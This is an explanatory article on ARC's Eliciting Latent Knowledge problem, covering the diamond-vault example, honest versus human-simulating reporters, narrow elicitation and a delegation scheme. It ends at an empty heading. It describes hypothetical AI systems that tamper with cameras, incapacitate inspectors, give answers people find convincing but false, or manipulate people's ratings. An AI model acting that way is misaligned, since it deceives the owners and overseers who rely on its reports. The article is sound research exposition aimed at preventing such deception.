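# Narrow elicitation of latent knowledge and whether it is enough for safety

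## The diamond vault and the two ways an AI can answer

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it has worked out about the world, including facts that the people questioning it cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave the standard statement of the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. They examined many possible solutions and found a flaw in each. They concentrated on narrow elicitation, which covers only questions that people already understand and that have a clear right answer, and suggested that it might be enough to make very powerful AI safe to use.

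### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, a building that holds a single diamond. Its sensors and actuators can combine in enough ways to stop very sophisticated robberies, but the owner does not know how to operate them and can only watch the room through a camera. The owner therefore hands the controls to an AI.

One part of that AI, the predictor, takes camera footage and a candidate sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. The other part, the planner, is a search procedure that tries many sequences. People watch forecast videos and rate them, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the vault carries out the plan whose forecast that model rates highest. This design is attractive because nobody has to understand the plan itself, and a plan that defeats a skilled thief may be far too complicated for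 a person to follow.

The weakness is that people rate only the video a plan produces. A plan that keeps the diamond on its pedestal yields a video of a diamond on a pedestal, but so does a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake or feeds the camera a false picture. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a popular retelling, a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The AI might be able to stop the thief easily, but training gives it no incentive to, because the photograph produces the picture that training rewards. The AI can therefore fail to protect the diamond without any ill will.

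Christiano and colleagues think independent sensors, such as extra cameras, are worth having, but they don't rely on them because a strong enough planner may find a way around any fixed set. An owner who must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is already in a bad position. A human inspector counts as another sensor, and in the worst case the AI incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself.

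ARC looks for help inside the predictor instead. Suppose a plan puts a false picture in front of the camera. The predictor can forecast the video correctly only if its computation accounts for the false picture, because the real room would have produced different footage. In that sense it "knows" about the tampering. ARC has no formal definition of knowledge, but one of its working criteria is that some feature of the computation reliably tracks the fact and improves the forecasts. The owner needs a way to get that information out.

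### Two reporters that training cannot tell apart

ARC first proposes attaching a reporter, an additional output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. The owner could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" about every plan and reject those where the answer is no, without learning how the theft would have worked.

The reporter needs training examples with correct answers, and people can supply those only for situations they understand. So a weak AI first runs the vault using simple plans, some of which involve obvious tampering. People label these cases, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match the labels. Researchers hope that a reporter that answers all the easy cases correctly will also be honest on hard ones.

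Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both earn the perfect record. The direct translator takes what the predictor represents about the room, converts it into human terms and answers from that. The human simulator takes only the plan and the forecast video, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer. The two part company in only one kind of case:

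| What happens in the vault | What a person concludes | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on the pedestal, under a simple plan | It is there | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in plain view | It is gone | No | No | Yes |
| A thief covers the lens clumsily and takes it | It is gone | No | No | Yes |
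| A plan swaps it for a fake that no person could detect | It is there | No | Yes | No |

Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how far the reporter's answers are from the labels. The two reporters give the same answers on the first three rows, so they have the same loss and the data doesn't favour either one. The fourth row would separate them, but a person who tried to label it would write down the human simulator's answer. If people systematically mislabel even a few examples, the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and has a lower loss than the honest reporter.

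Better labelling rules out some bad reporters but not all of them. ARC considers letting a trusted person operate the vault, devise tricks that would fool other people, and label the results using inside knowledge. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would get some of these labels wrong. But a reporter could match all of them by imitating an ideal observer, one who checks for every trick a human operator could have thought of. It would still miss an attack that exploits a physical fact about transistors that no human knows. Giving the operator AI assistants would help people understand and label more cases, but ARC sees no guarantee that assisted human understanding will keep up with a predictor trained directly on the data.

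*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalises this argument. It models the AI, its surroundings and the people giving feedback as a causal diagram, and proves two results about agents that remain capable under every change of circumstances. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, every such agent ends up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that is indifferent between equally capable agents may still produce one that simulates the evaluator. The second result removes the guarantee of honesty but leaves open how often training would produce an honest agent. It also applies only to strategies that select on behaviour. It does not cover methods that examine the reporter's inner workings or prefer one kind of computation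 to another, and ARC spends much of its report looking for such a method.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on training language models, still uses the terms "direct translator" and "human simulator" from the vault example to describe the gap between what a model's internal features track and what its answers convey.

### When two world models do not match

Training often favours simple solutions, and the direct translator ought to be the simpler of the two if it only has to look up an answer that the predictor has already computed. Whether it is simpler depends on how the predictor represents the world. A world model is the set of things and relations that a person or a machine uses to represent what happens. The owner's world model contains a diamond, which may be in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The predictor's might contain no diamond, only a record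 of what is at each point in space. Translation is easy in this case, because the translator can go through the points, find the ones that contain diamond, and check which of the owner's options covers their location. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement that accompanied the study, calls this mapping between an AI's model and a human's the core difficulty.

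Christiano had written the problem out in symbols earlier in 2021, in *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. Let S be the set of histories a person can conceive of, P the person's estimate of how likely each one is, and O a rule giving what the cameras would show in each. The AI has its own versions, S′, P′ and O′. Both receive the same observations ω, and a function called Answer turns beliefs stated in human terms into a reply to a question q. The two ways of answering are then

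- human simulator: Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))
- direct translator: Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

The first line gives the human-style histories that would explain the observations. The second takes the histories in the AI's own terms that would explain them and applies c, a map from the AI's histories to the person's. The map might group small parts into whole objects, or sort plants into trees and other plants even though the AI classifies them differently.

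In one situation, a real cat is in the room. In another, a hacked camera shows a video of a cat. The map c sends the first to "real cat" and the second to "hacked camera". The human simulator uses only the video, which is the same in both situations, so it maps both to "real cat". The two formulas agree unless the observations are misleading.

The formulas also show how much information is needed to specify each reporter. The human simulator needs P and O, which describe how people reason, and that description does not grow as the AI improves. The direct translator needs c, and nobody can put an upper limit on how complicated c might be. If the predictor works in terms different enough from human ones, the honest reporter becomes more complicated than the human simulator, and a preference for simplicity selects the simulator. Christiano calls the argument shaky in places in his post, and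 it is, because no one has measured c for a real system. In its report, ARC does not expect a tidy mismatch in which people think of solid objects and the AI thinks of atoms. It worries more that the AI's internal workings will be so tangled that they contain nothing a person would recognise as a concept.

### When a question loses its clear answer

A question can be clear even when the AI and the person asking it have different world models. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that describes everything as constantly shifting physical fields, and a person who asks it, "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" The AI's description may contain no lasting object called a chair. The right answer is still yes, because the chair stayed put, which is what the person is asking about and why the chair looks the same as it did before. If someone had replaced the chair with an identical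 one, the right answer would be no, however ingenious the method.

Now suppose someone replaces the chair one small piece at a time until no original part remains. A person could watch the whole operation, know every fact about it, and still be unable to say whether it is the same chair. Philosophers would call this an absolute borderline case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes it from a relative borderline case, in which the question has an answer but the means of finding it are inadequate. The hidden theft in the vault is a relative case, because the diamond is gone and the owner cannot tell, but better information would settle the question. The rebuilt chair involves what the encyclopedia calls "incompleteness in the question itself", so an honest reporter has no definite answer to give.

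Borderline cases tend to arise in unfamiliar circumstances, because people do not develop criteria for decisions they have never had to make. This matters for an AI that can create circumstances nobody has met before. But a hard question can also look unanswerable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the warning that people who declare a question indeterminate too early stop looking for its answer. Even when one question about a case has no definite answer, a related question can have one. Whether the rebuilt chair is "the same" may have no answer, but the claim that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it is plainly false.

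### Why ARC chose the narrow target

ARC's method is a game between a "builder", who proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker", who looks for any possible case, however unlikely, in which the strategy would produce a dishonest reporter. If the breaker finds even one, the builder has to start over. ARC works this way because it fears that a method that works on today's systems could fail soon after AI surpasses people, with little warning and little time to find another.

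Christiano and colleagues count a win for the breaker only when the AI understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and has the information to know that it is wrong. The stolen diamond meets this test, but the rebuilt chair does not, because nobody could show that either answer to "is it the same?" was wrong. The rule therefore limits the search to clear questions. ARC thought this was a sensible place to start, whether or not a harder problem remained, because every strategy it had examined already failed on clear cases.

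That reason for starting narrow is methodological, and it does not imply that a narrow solution would keep anyone safe. Narrow elicitation can ensure safety only if it is both possible and sufficient, and these are separate questions. It is possible if some way of training yields the direct translator on clear questions, however the predictor works. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that the worst-case problem has a solution at perhaps 50 per cent. ARC saw "a good chance" that narrow elicitation would be sufficient, but an owner with a perfectly honest reporter could still be harmed by something that no clear question covers.

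## What narrow elicitation asks an AI to report

ARC's target applies to each answer individually. When asked a question, the finished AI must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than some other answer. Christiano and colleagues put "knows" in quotation marks because they have informal tests for it but no definition.

The condition allows mistakes that the AI itself makes. If a thief fools both the owner and the predictor, a reporter that answers that the diamond is safe still meets the condition, because the AI had no better answer to give.

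The reporter's honesty doesn't depend on its motives either. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a post for people new to the problem, explains that a human simulator need not want to look good to people, or want anything at all. It works out answers much as a person would, even though it could have looked them up in the predictor, so it can't answer questions that are too hard for a person. The direct translator is honest because it gets its answers from the predictor.

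ARC also compares the honest AI with an "unaligned benchmark", the AI a developer would get by training for the original task alone. The honest AI has to do that task about as well, run at a similar speed and take a similar amount of computation to train. If it were much worse in these respects, developers would have a reason to choose a dishonest AI instead.

### Tests for what an AI "knows"

The informal tests describe a case in which an AI plainly knew better. Suppose a thief puts a false picture in front of the vault's camera and takes the diamond. The predictor correctly forecasts footage of a diamond, and the reporter denies that anyone has tampered with the camera. The denial breaks ARC's condition if all of these hold:

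1. The question is plainly about something in the world, both here and in the training examples that bear on it.
2. The two possible answers are far apart. For a quantity, the gap between them must be large compared with the uncertainty about it and any looseness in its definition.
3. The thing in question has observable effects that people roughly understand. A picture over the lens changes what the camera shows.
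4. The AI understands how people talk about the subject. It can predict what they would say about tampering, even in hypothetical cases, and it answers correctly where people can judge for themselves.
5. The fact matters to the AI's original task. The best forecast with a false picture in place differs sharply from the best forecast without one.
6. Some feature of the AI's computation reliably tracks the fact, and the AI forecasts better because of it.
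7. The same feature helps in this particular case. The forecast of a diamond is right only because of the false picture. With nothing over the lens, the camera would have shown an empty pedestal.

On these tests, information that sits in the AI without affecting its forecasts does not count as knowledge. Nor does the AI have to be able to notice or describe what it knows. It is enough that its forecasts depend on the fact. (Whether a computation of this kind amounts to a belief is a separate dispute.)

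ARC regards a case that meets all seven tests as compelling evidence against a training method, but it doesn't offer them as a definition. A case might meet every test and still leave people doubting that the AI knew. An AI might also know something without meeting them all, as seems to happen with the perfect replica. The footage would have looked the same if the real diamond had stayed on its pedestal, so the forecast would have been equally good if the reporter's "yes, it is there" had been true. The replica case therefore fails the last test on its plainest reading. ARC still counts it as a clear case. The predictor expects footage of a diamond because it expects the swap, and the swap removes the real diamond from the room.

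### What an honest AI may leave unsaid

Unlike ARC's narrow target, ambitious elicitation would require an AI to settle borderline questions, explain concepts that people don't yet have, and say whether someone is influencing people in ways they would reject.

Christiano and colleagues contrast a quick swap and getaway, a clear case of theft, with a process that replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years. With the slow replacement, people could argue either way about whether the original diamond is still there, and neither answer would count as a failure.

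Some events are so far outside human understanding that nobody could even ask about them. An honest AI may attribute these to chance, meaning anything that people's own picture of the world treats as noise. If that picture is rich enough, ARC would prefer the AI to say that something beyond the person's understanding has happened, but it doesn't think the difference matters much.

Narrow elicitation also does not ask an AI for value judgments. "How good are the consequences of this action?" is not a narrow question, because over a long enough future the answer would depend on ideas people have not yet developed. ARC gives the example of whether some alien form of life has moral value.

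Even with these exclusions, an AI must report a theft that was complicated. In the discussion under the Alignment Research Center's announcement, Ajeya Cotra distinguishes the means of a theft from its outcome. A robber might use technology that no person could understand even with an explanation, but people understand what it means for the diamond to be gone, so the AI has to report that it is gone.

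Mark Xu, in the same discussion, calls a question narrow if every possible state of the world would settle it, and wants answers about the diamond "no matter how alien the world gets". Taken literally, this is too strong, since the atom-by-atom replacement is a state of the world that doesn't settle whether the same diamond is there. Another reply in the thread gives a better account, using the example of a house with one ordinary room and one in which everything has become strange. Questions about the ordinary room stay clear whatever has happened in the other. In practice the ordinary and the strange would be much more mixed up, so whether a particular question is clear depends on the situation.

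ARC's report sets aside half of the work, which it identifies as model splintering, the problem of how to carry a goal over from one world model to another. That problem assumes a partial translation between the two models, which would already be enough for narrow elicitation.

### Honest and simulated answers in numbers

Christiano's 2021 formalism can be used to calculate each reporter's answers. A person's world model is (S, P, Ω, O) and the AI's is (S′, P′, Ω, O′). They share only Ω, the set of possible observations, such as videos. As before, S holds the histories a person can conceive of, O gives what the cameras would show in each, and c maps the AI's histories to the person's. The probabilities in P combine a starting guess (cars are probably on roads, fish are probably in the sea) with rules for how things change.

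Two parties can share every observation and still differ in what they know. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its camera and laser-ranging data to its operator. The operator receives every point the laser measures but, unlike the AI, can't read shapes from them. The AI may therefore have a good estimate of an object's size and distance when the operator doesn't.

Christiano calls the direct translator's rule IntendedAnswer and the human simulator's rule HumanAnswer. IntendedAnswer applies c to the AI's histories. HumanAnswer in effect uses another map, c\*, which takes an AI history, works out what the camera would show, and returns the histories a person would infer from that footage:

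c\*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

Suppose the predictor has analysed a plan and assigns a 90 per cent probability to a replica being on the pedestal, 8 per cent to the real diamond and 2 per cent to an empty pedestal. A person who sees a diamond on video is 99 per cent sure that it is real. The owner asks how likely the real diamond is to be there.

| Outcome | AI's probability | Footage | Person's confidence in a real diamond | Added to the honest answer | Added to the simulated answer |
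|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replica | 90% | A diamond | 99% | 0% | 89.1% |
| Real diamond | 8% | A diamond | 99% | 8% | 7.9% |
| Empty pedestal | 2% | No diamond | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | | 8% | 97% |

In symbols, with square brackets standing for 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 if it is false:

- IntendedAnswer = Σ P′(s′) × [c(s′) has the real diamond on the pedestal] = 0.08
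- HumanAnswer = Σ P′(s′) × P(real diamond | O(s) = O′(s′)) = 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.08 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0 ≈ 0.97

The person's 99 per cent may be a sensible estimate for ordinary vaults. The simulated answer is wrong because it relies only on the footage the AI predicts, which doesn't show that most of the diamonds on screen will be replicas. The 89-point gap easily meets ARC's test that the two answers be far apart. If the AI had thought a replica very unlikely, the two reporters would have given nearly the same figure and there would have been no failure.

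A human simulator can also report danger and still be badly wrong. In an example from ARC's report, some plans repeatedly access one location in the vault's computer memory, which looks harmless but helps to corrupt the camera. For these plans, the AI puts the chance of tampering at 49 per cent and the chance that the vault stops the robber at 1 per cent, so it expects the diamond to look safe about half the time. A person notices the memory access but misses its significance, and gives each possibility 1 per cent. If the diamond looks safe, this person considers the two explanations equally likely. The human simulator therefore splits the AI's 50 per cent evenly and reports a 25 per cent chance of tampering and a 25 per cent chance that the diamond is safe, when an honest report would give 49 and 1 per cent.

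No one can write out c for a real vault, but it is possible in a simple enough universe. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The AI models every cell, while the person sees only a coarse picture of 1,000 by 1,000 readings, updated every 100 million steps. Each reading is a count of the living cells in a square 10 million cells wide. From these counts the person has worked out that the world contains three kinds of thing: still life, which doesn't change; soup, which churns unpredictably; and gliders, which are small and travel diagonally.

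This person needs one glider to travel undisturbed and builds thick walls of still life around its path. An adversary turns part of a wall into a special soup that keeps its cell count steady, and uses the gap to knock the glider off course. The counts look the same as before, so the wall seems intact and HumanAnswer gives "still life", while IntendedAnswer gives "soup". In ARC's version of this universe, the direct translator has a list of the cell patterns that make up each kind of object. To find the probability of an object at some place and time, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which the right pattern appears there at that time.

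The map c necessarily discards information. If the AI keeps track of bacteria and the person has never heard of them, c keeps only the fact that Alice is ill, so her illness seems to progress randomly. If she carries a few unusual bacteria that will do her no harm, neither "ill" nor "well" is quite right. Christiano thought it would be better for the AI to convey some of that detail, though he did not think safety depended on it.

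An honest answer can therefore be true and still leave the person baffled. The Game of Life has patterns that emit gliders one after another. The person in the example doesn't know about these patterns and mistakes them for soup, which releases a glider only occasionally. If the AI reports that a billion gliders are about to emerge, the person has to accept an event that is nearly impossible under their own model. The same post describes an AI that tells someone a sandcastle is about to appear in their bedroom. The cause is a technology the person doesn't understand.

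### Asking why things look normal

Suppose a powerful AI is in charge, and predicted camera footage shows people who look safe and happy. The footage could be misleading. The data might not come from the camera, or the camera might be pointed at a video. The apparent people on camera might be automata, or actors trained to seem happy. They might even be the original people, with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons.

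Christiano and colleagues ask why the people on camera look the way they do, rather than whether each figure is a person and whether that person is happy. A reporter that tried to classify the figures would need definitions that hold up against every imitation a clever planner could devise, including people whose brains are partly machine. In the ordinary explanation, the AI kept the people safe, they went on with their lives, and working sensors recorded them. Each alternative breaks this causal chain somewhere. Once it is broken, the footage could show almost anything, and it shows normal life only because someone deliberately made it do so.

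The AI has to distinguish the ordinary explanation from all the others, but it doesn't have to say which of the others is true. ARC tests this idea on several awkward cases.

Suppose a man on camera looks just like the man who was there yesterday. He may be the same man, since people change little in a day, or someone may have kidnapped him and put a carefully chosen double in his place. If he was kidnapped, the AI must not explain the resemblance by saying he is the same man. ARC would accept the answer that the resemblance came about by chance. That describes a kidnapping poorly, but it tells the owner that this is not yesterday's man. The allowance is best read as covering methods that people could not follow. If an ordinary gang kidnapped the man and the owner asks whether anyone did, the AI should say yes, because the question is clear and the AI knows the answer.

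**The replaced chair.** If the chair has been rebuilt piece by piece, the AI must not say that nothing has happened to it. ARC extends this to the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about a ship whose planks are all gradually replaced. The ship keeps its appearance because the people who repair it choose similar planks, and the AI must not report that it looks the same because it was left alone. The AI may treat the method of replacement as chance if the method depends on principles people don't understand. The case in which the diamond's atoms are slowly replaced becomes easier in the same way, because there is an answer to whether the diamond has been left untouched, though there may be none to whether it is the same diamond.

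Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain altered the electrical field around a neuron. If Alice asks the AI why he chose that number, it may answer "randomness". People expect no further explanation of such a choice and already treat the detailed chemistry of neurons as noise, so ARC treats the machines the same way.

Alice then asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". This time people can explain his answer by saying that he learned it and is honestly recalling it. They don't know how recall works in the brain, but their explanation still refers to whatever mechanism does the recalling. If someone has replaced that part of Bob's brain with a machine that computes "Paris", the AI must not say that he answered because he learned it in school. What the AI has to report therefore depends on what people already think they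 can explain. The AI could leave out machines that only nudged choices people regard as random, and ARC needs some other protection against them.

Suppose an AI knows that viruses cause flu, but the people questioning it blame miasma, a kind of bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party, miasma is the only explanation these people have for the cluster. ARC would like the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real causes the clusters of illness that people attribute to miasma. If a bioterrorist instead found the guest list and poisoned everyone on it, the pattern of illness would be the same, but the AI should not attribute it to miasma. It may treat the resemblance to an ordinary outbreak as a coincidence. The AI does not have to teach anyone about germs in either case.

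ARC would not require this of an AI, because people's idea of miasma is too vague to support unambiguous statements. A wrong answer about it would therefore never count as a failure. Even so, the preferred answer shows how limited narrow honesty can be, since the AI confirms an explanation based on a theory it knows to be false. That may help someone who wants to know whether this was an ordinary outbreak, but it could mislead someone choosing a treatment.

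In one example, the owner asks an AI to put a strawberry on a plate, and the AI assembles one from scratch. ARC doesn't expect a reliable answer to "is that really a strawberry?", because nobody has settled which arrangements of atoms count as one. It does expect a clear answer to why the object is the way it is. If the AI built it by means that people can't follow, it may say that the atoms came together at random or that something happened that people don't understand. It must not say that someone picked the strawberry from a plant.

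An owner who wants a strawberry from a plant can also ask the AI where the plant came from. The plant might be artificial but have the correct DNA, and people may not be able to say whether that counts as a strawberry plant. The owner can ask whether it grew from a seed, whether the seed came from an earlier plant, and so on, back to a plant that was alive before the AI did anything unusual in the world. Nobody doubts that this earlier plant was a strawberry plant, and each step from it to the plate is either ordinary or not. The owner therefore doesn't need a definition of a strawberry that covers every possible arrangement of atoms.

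A drawback of this approach is that a strawberry made in a new and harmless way gets the same strange explanation as one made in a dangerous way. People who ask about causes learn that something unusual happened, but they still have to decide whether they mind.

### Whether the target is well defined

ARC's condition depends on the words "knows" and "unambiguous", and people have to judge when each applies. Christiano and colleagues call this unsatisfying and don't expect a formal definition until someone has solved the problem.

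Ramana Kumar, commenting under the announcement, doubted that a fact could coherently be both unambiguous and undetectable. Xu had said that a diamond could be definitely present even though no set of observations would reveal it, because of a fake or because tiny robots were filtering what people saw. Kumar replied that these looked like the same ambiguity. If people may first disable the robots, then some observation would settle the matter. ARC answered by imagining a toy universe whose workings are fully known. There, one can identify exactly which features normally lead the inhabitants to believe in a diamond and check whether those features are present, even if the inhabitants have no way to find out. The Game of Life is such a universe, and the self-regulating soup in the wall is a definite fact there regardless of the counts.

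That answers Kumar for universes that someone can inspect from outside. No one can inspect the real world that way, so it is hard to say what c should be. ARC suggests that the predictor and the person both forecast well because both of their models correspond to reality, so an honest translation should go from the AI's model to reality and then to the person's model. ARC has no precise way to specify such a translation, or even to show that one must exist. *ELK Thought Dump* compares the task with that of the radical interpreter, a figure in philosophy who has to work out what an unknown language means. On one theory of truth, the interpreter would have to know all the physical facts the language could refer to in order to match its sentences to them, and the people who train a reporter don't have those facts.

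Charlie Steiner had a different objection to the word "unambiguous". He accepted eliciting knowledge for judgments that people are good at, but he worried about assuming, until something goes wrong, that people are good at every judgment of interest. Whether a diamond is "the same" depends in part on how people model diamonds, and pressure to find unusual plans could lead to exactly the cases where that dependence shows.

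ARC replied to a similar worry elsewhere in the thread with something close to a working test. An AI's answer probably isn't unambiguously bad if there is any way of revealing the facts that would lead a person to defensibly agree with it. This standard is lenient because an answer can pass on one favourable presentation of the facts, even if people would reject it after seeing others. The test also moves the difficulty from "unambiguously" to "defensibly", because people still have to judge which agreements are defensible.

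ARC's main defence is that none of this has mattered yet, because every training method it has considered fails on straightforward questions. A method whose failures were open to dispute about what the AI "really" knew would be a large improvement.

The defence works for rejecting a method, because one clear failure is enough to do so. Accepting a method is harder, because even if it passed every clear case, its supporters would have to show that the remaining doubtful cases were harmless, and informal tests would be of little help. ARC concedes in the discussion that a precise definition might help solve the problem, even if nobody needs one to see that current methods fail. It also accepts that its counterexamples may have flaws it hasn't recognised.

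Proving that no method of some kind can work also requires a definition, and Friedl and colleagues provide one. They note that philosophers have no agreed theory of knowledge, and they represent an AI's beliefs as a causal model of the world. In their framework, a question names one variable in a diagram of the environment and an answer gives its value, so every question has a right answer by construction. This makes exact theorems possible, but it excludes cases like the rebuilt chair and questions that become unclear over time.

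## The case that narrow elicitation is enough

Suppose someone finds a training method that yields the direct translator on every clear question. The owner of a powerful AI can then ask whether a plan leaves the people of a city alive, and can trust the answer. The owner still can't ask which plan leads to the best future, since that is not a clear question. Christiano and colleagues argue that nobody needs that answer yet, because people can work it out later while an AI keeps them safe.

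### Four premises

The sufficiency argument has four premises:

1. Honest answers to clear questions show whether people are safe, for example whether they are alive, fed and healthy.
2. In a world that is going well, those questions stay clear.
3. People who stay safe can grow wiser and later settle the hard questions about what they want.
4. In the meantime, an AI can gather resources and keep options open for them, about as effectively as a rival AI could for itself.

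The first premise replaces the question of whether the diamond is safe with the question of whether people are safe. A person who can't follow an AI's plan for the economy can still ask whether anyone goes hungry under it. The premise assumes that events too strange for people to ask about matter only through effects they can ask about.

Under the second premise, which critics dispute, people can treat an unclear case as a bad sign. Suppose one plan leaves everyone living much as before, and another gradually replaces most of each person's brain with machinery. People may be unable to say whether the original inhabitants survive the second plan, but they can reject it simply because it raises that question. They lose little by doing so as long as enough ordinary plans remain.

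Under the third premise, ARC claims that later people will be better placed to reach the right conclusions, but does not promise that they will. They will have many generations to try, and they can build any tool that people could build today, including other kinds of AI. If they fail, ARC doubts that anyone could have succeeded.

The argument needs the fourth premise because of competition. An AI that only kept people comfortable might lose to one that spent all its effort on gaining power, and those people would eventually have nothing left to decide.

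The argument is attractive mainly because people today only have to recognise ordinary life when an honest reporter describes it. They don't have to describe a good future or check an AI's idea of one.

ARC says there is a "good chance" that the conclusion is true but gives no probability. If it is true, researchers should not reject a training method merely because it could never handle the ambitious problem. ARC also has a methodological reason for starting with the narrow problem, which holds even if the conclusion is false, and it tells most readers to focus on that reason.

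### From tomorrow's meals to the far future

An AI has to choose between actions, and "are the people safe?" does not rank two plans that both keep them safe. ARC's proposal for ranking them is the delegation scheme, in which people judge only near-term events and leave harder judgments to their future selves. In a simple world without chance, it works as follows:

1. The AI considers the possible worlds that could follow from its actions. Most of them contain people to whom the owner might hand over later decisions, usually versions of the owner a day older.
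2. The owner asks clear questions about what happens to these candidates over the next 24 hours. In ARC's example, one candidate is the owner tomorrow if the AI locks the door, and another is the owner tomorrow if it doesn't. If one of them has missed a meal, the owner will probably prefer the other.
3. The owner picks the candidate whose decisions they trust most. Call this person H₁.
4. H₁ picks the next delegate, H₂, in the same way. Since H₁ lives in the future and nobody can consult them, the AI predicts what they would ask and whom they would choose.
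5. The process repeats many times, through H₃, H₄ and so on, to a final delegate.
6. The AI predicts how much the final delegate would like each action available today, and picks an action on that basis.

If U with a person's name attached stands for that person's rating, the two rules are

- next delegate: Hₜ₊₁ = the candidate h with the highest U(Hₜ, h)
- today's action: the action a with the highest U(H_limit, a), where H_limit is the final delegate

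Suppose an AI can either buy a stretch of desert or leave the money in the bank. The owner will be equally well fed tomorrow either way and has no opinion about which to choose. Decades later, the final delegate knows that the desert was the best site for something people turned out to want badly. If the AI can foresee, even roughly, that later people will be glad to have the land, it buys the desert. The owner has in effect expressed a preference about something they don't understand, through a series of people who each understood a little more.

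Under the scheme, someone about to die can hand over to another person, and someone who is unsure can take longer before handing over. ARC would also help them with the questions. For instance, two AIs might debate which candidate deserves more trust, each supporting its forecasts by questioning the honest reporter. A firm or a group of friends could replace the single owner. In practice, each delegate would rate the state of the world as well as choose a successor, so the AI could start learning what people like before the last delegate is reached.

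Chance makes the scheme harder to define. The owner can only choose a probability distribution over delegates, and the members of that distribution then have to choose the next one together. ARC would pick the distribution with the highest expected rating from a randomly drawn member:

Dₜ₊₁ = the distribution D with the highest average of U(h, D), for h drawn from Dₜ

To average these ratings, someone has to decide how one delegate's strong preference compares with another's mild one. ARC believes such questions have workable answers but doesn't give them. The AI must also answer conditional questions, such as what the owner would say next week if the AI took one action now and another later. An honest reporter may not be able to answer these, because narrow elicitation covers only what the AI already works out. ARC is hopeful because any AI that plans far ahead has to consider such possibilities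 at least implicitly.

Philosophers and AI researchers call this general approach indirect normativity. It means specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions (*Indirect normativity*, Effective Altruism Forum reference entry). *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) offered one version. Christiano did not consider it an adequate solution, but he thought it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

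The 2012 version was precise in that it gave a program that would output the value of an outcome if someone could run it for long enough. In the discussion under ARC's announcement, Christiano explained that he had moved away from it because an AI capable of gaining power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition. The definition also depended on the decisions of hypothetical people who were very unlike real ones and might reach bad conclusions. The delegation scheme is less precise, but it relies on people living in the real world under their AI's protection, and on questions that a competent AI should find fairly easy.

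### Judging a world from outside it

If an AI rates its plans by how happy future people are with the results, the people who live in a world also rate it, and the AI could improve the ratings by changing them. It may be hard to build up resources in a competitive economy and much easier to talk people into being delighted with very little.

ARC therefore has a person in one possible future rate a different possible future. That person learns about the other future by questioning today's AI, much as the vault's owner examines a plan before the vault carries it out. If the AI manipulates people in the rated future into contentment, the score does not rise, because someone outside that future gives it. ARC calls this a special case of decoupled reinforcement learning, a 2018 proposal by Tom Everitt for training agents on feedback they cannot corrupt.

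The separation also creates problems, because a judge may want different things from everyone in the world they are rating, and could rate that world lower as a result.

A worse difficulty arises when delegates discover an old mistake. Suppose the AI neglects to gather resources, and the people it looks after find out only when they ask for something it can't provide. The AI should foresee their disappointment and act differently today. Christiano suggests that the delegates need not know they are judging the past. They say what they want next, and if the AI could not provide it in their world, it chooses a different future.

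Wiser delegates might still realise that one of these early decisions was bad. If they report it, the AI will choose a history in which they never exist, so they have a reason to keep quiet. Christiano also foresees people looking for signs that a possible future is their own and preferring it for that reason. They would then approve of their world whether or not the AI gathered resources for them, so the AI would gain nothing by doing so. He wrote that it was "not really clear how to handle that", though he thought many other ways of defining an AI's values had a worse version of the same problem.

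### What the AI and the people must be able to do

ARC lists four assumptions behind the scheme:

- It is relatively easy to keep people safe and fairly happy while an AI carries out complex plans to gain influence and keep options open.
- People accept a future in which AIs mostly wait for them to work out what is good and meanwhile take care of the basics, as people now understand them. Doing so must also be compatible with gathering resources.
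- The AI can reason about what people want, and what future people will say, at least as well as ARC does in its report.
- The people involved are basically reasonable and can follow reasoning of the same difficulty.

ARC accepts that no AI could predict in any detail the verdict of someone thousands of steps down a chain, but argues that it doesn't have to. An AI can be confident that later people will be unhappy to find themselves powerless, without knowing what they would have done with power. An unaligned AI faces a similar planning problem, because it must gather resources that later copies of itself will use to gather more. The aligned AI must also understand what people mean by "safe" and how they want to change. If no AI can influence the distant future, an aligned AI loses nothing by concentrating on the near term.

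A commenter under ARC's announcement pointed out a gap in the comparison with an unaligned AI. An AI seeking power needs accurate forecasts only of likely futures, whereas a chain of favourite delegates could lead into a very unlikely one. The AI might then have to answer on behalf of people in a world too strange for it to predict. Christiano replied that he would want every delegate to be very similar to the people who will actually exist. This makes the forecasts easier, but it also limits each person's choice of delegate.

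### Keeping up with an unaligned rival

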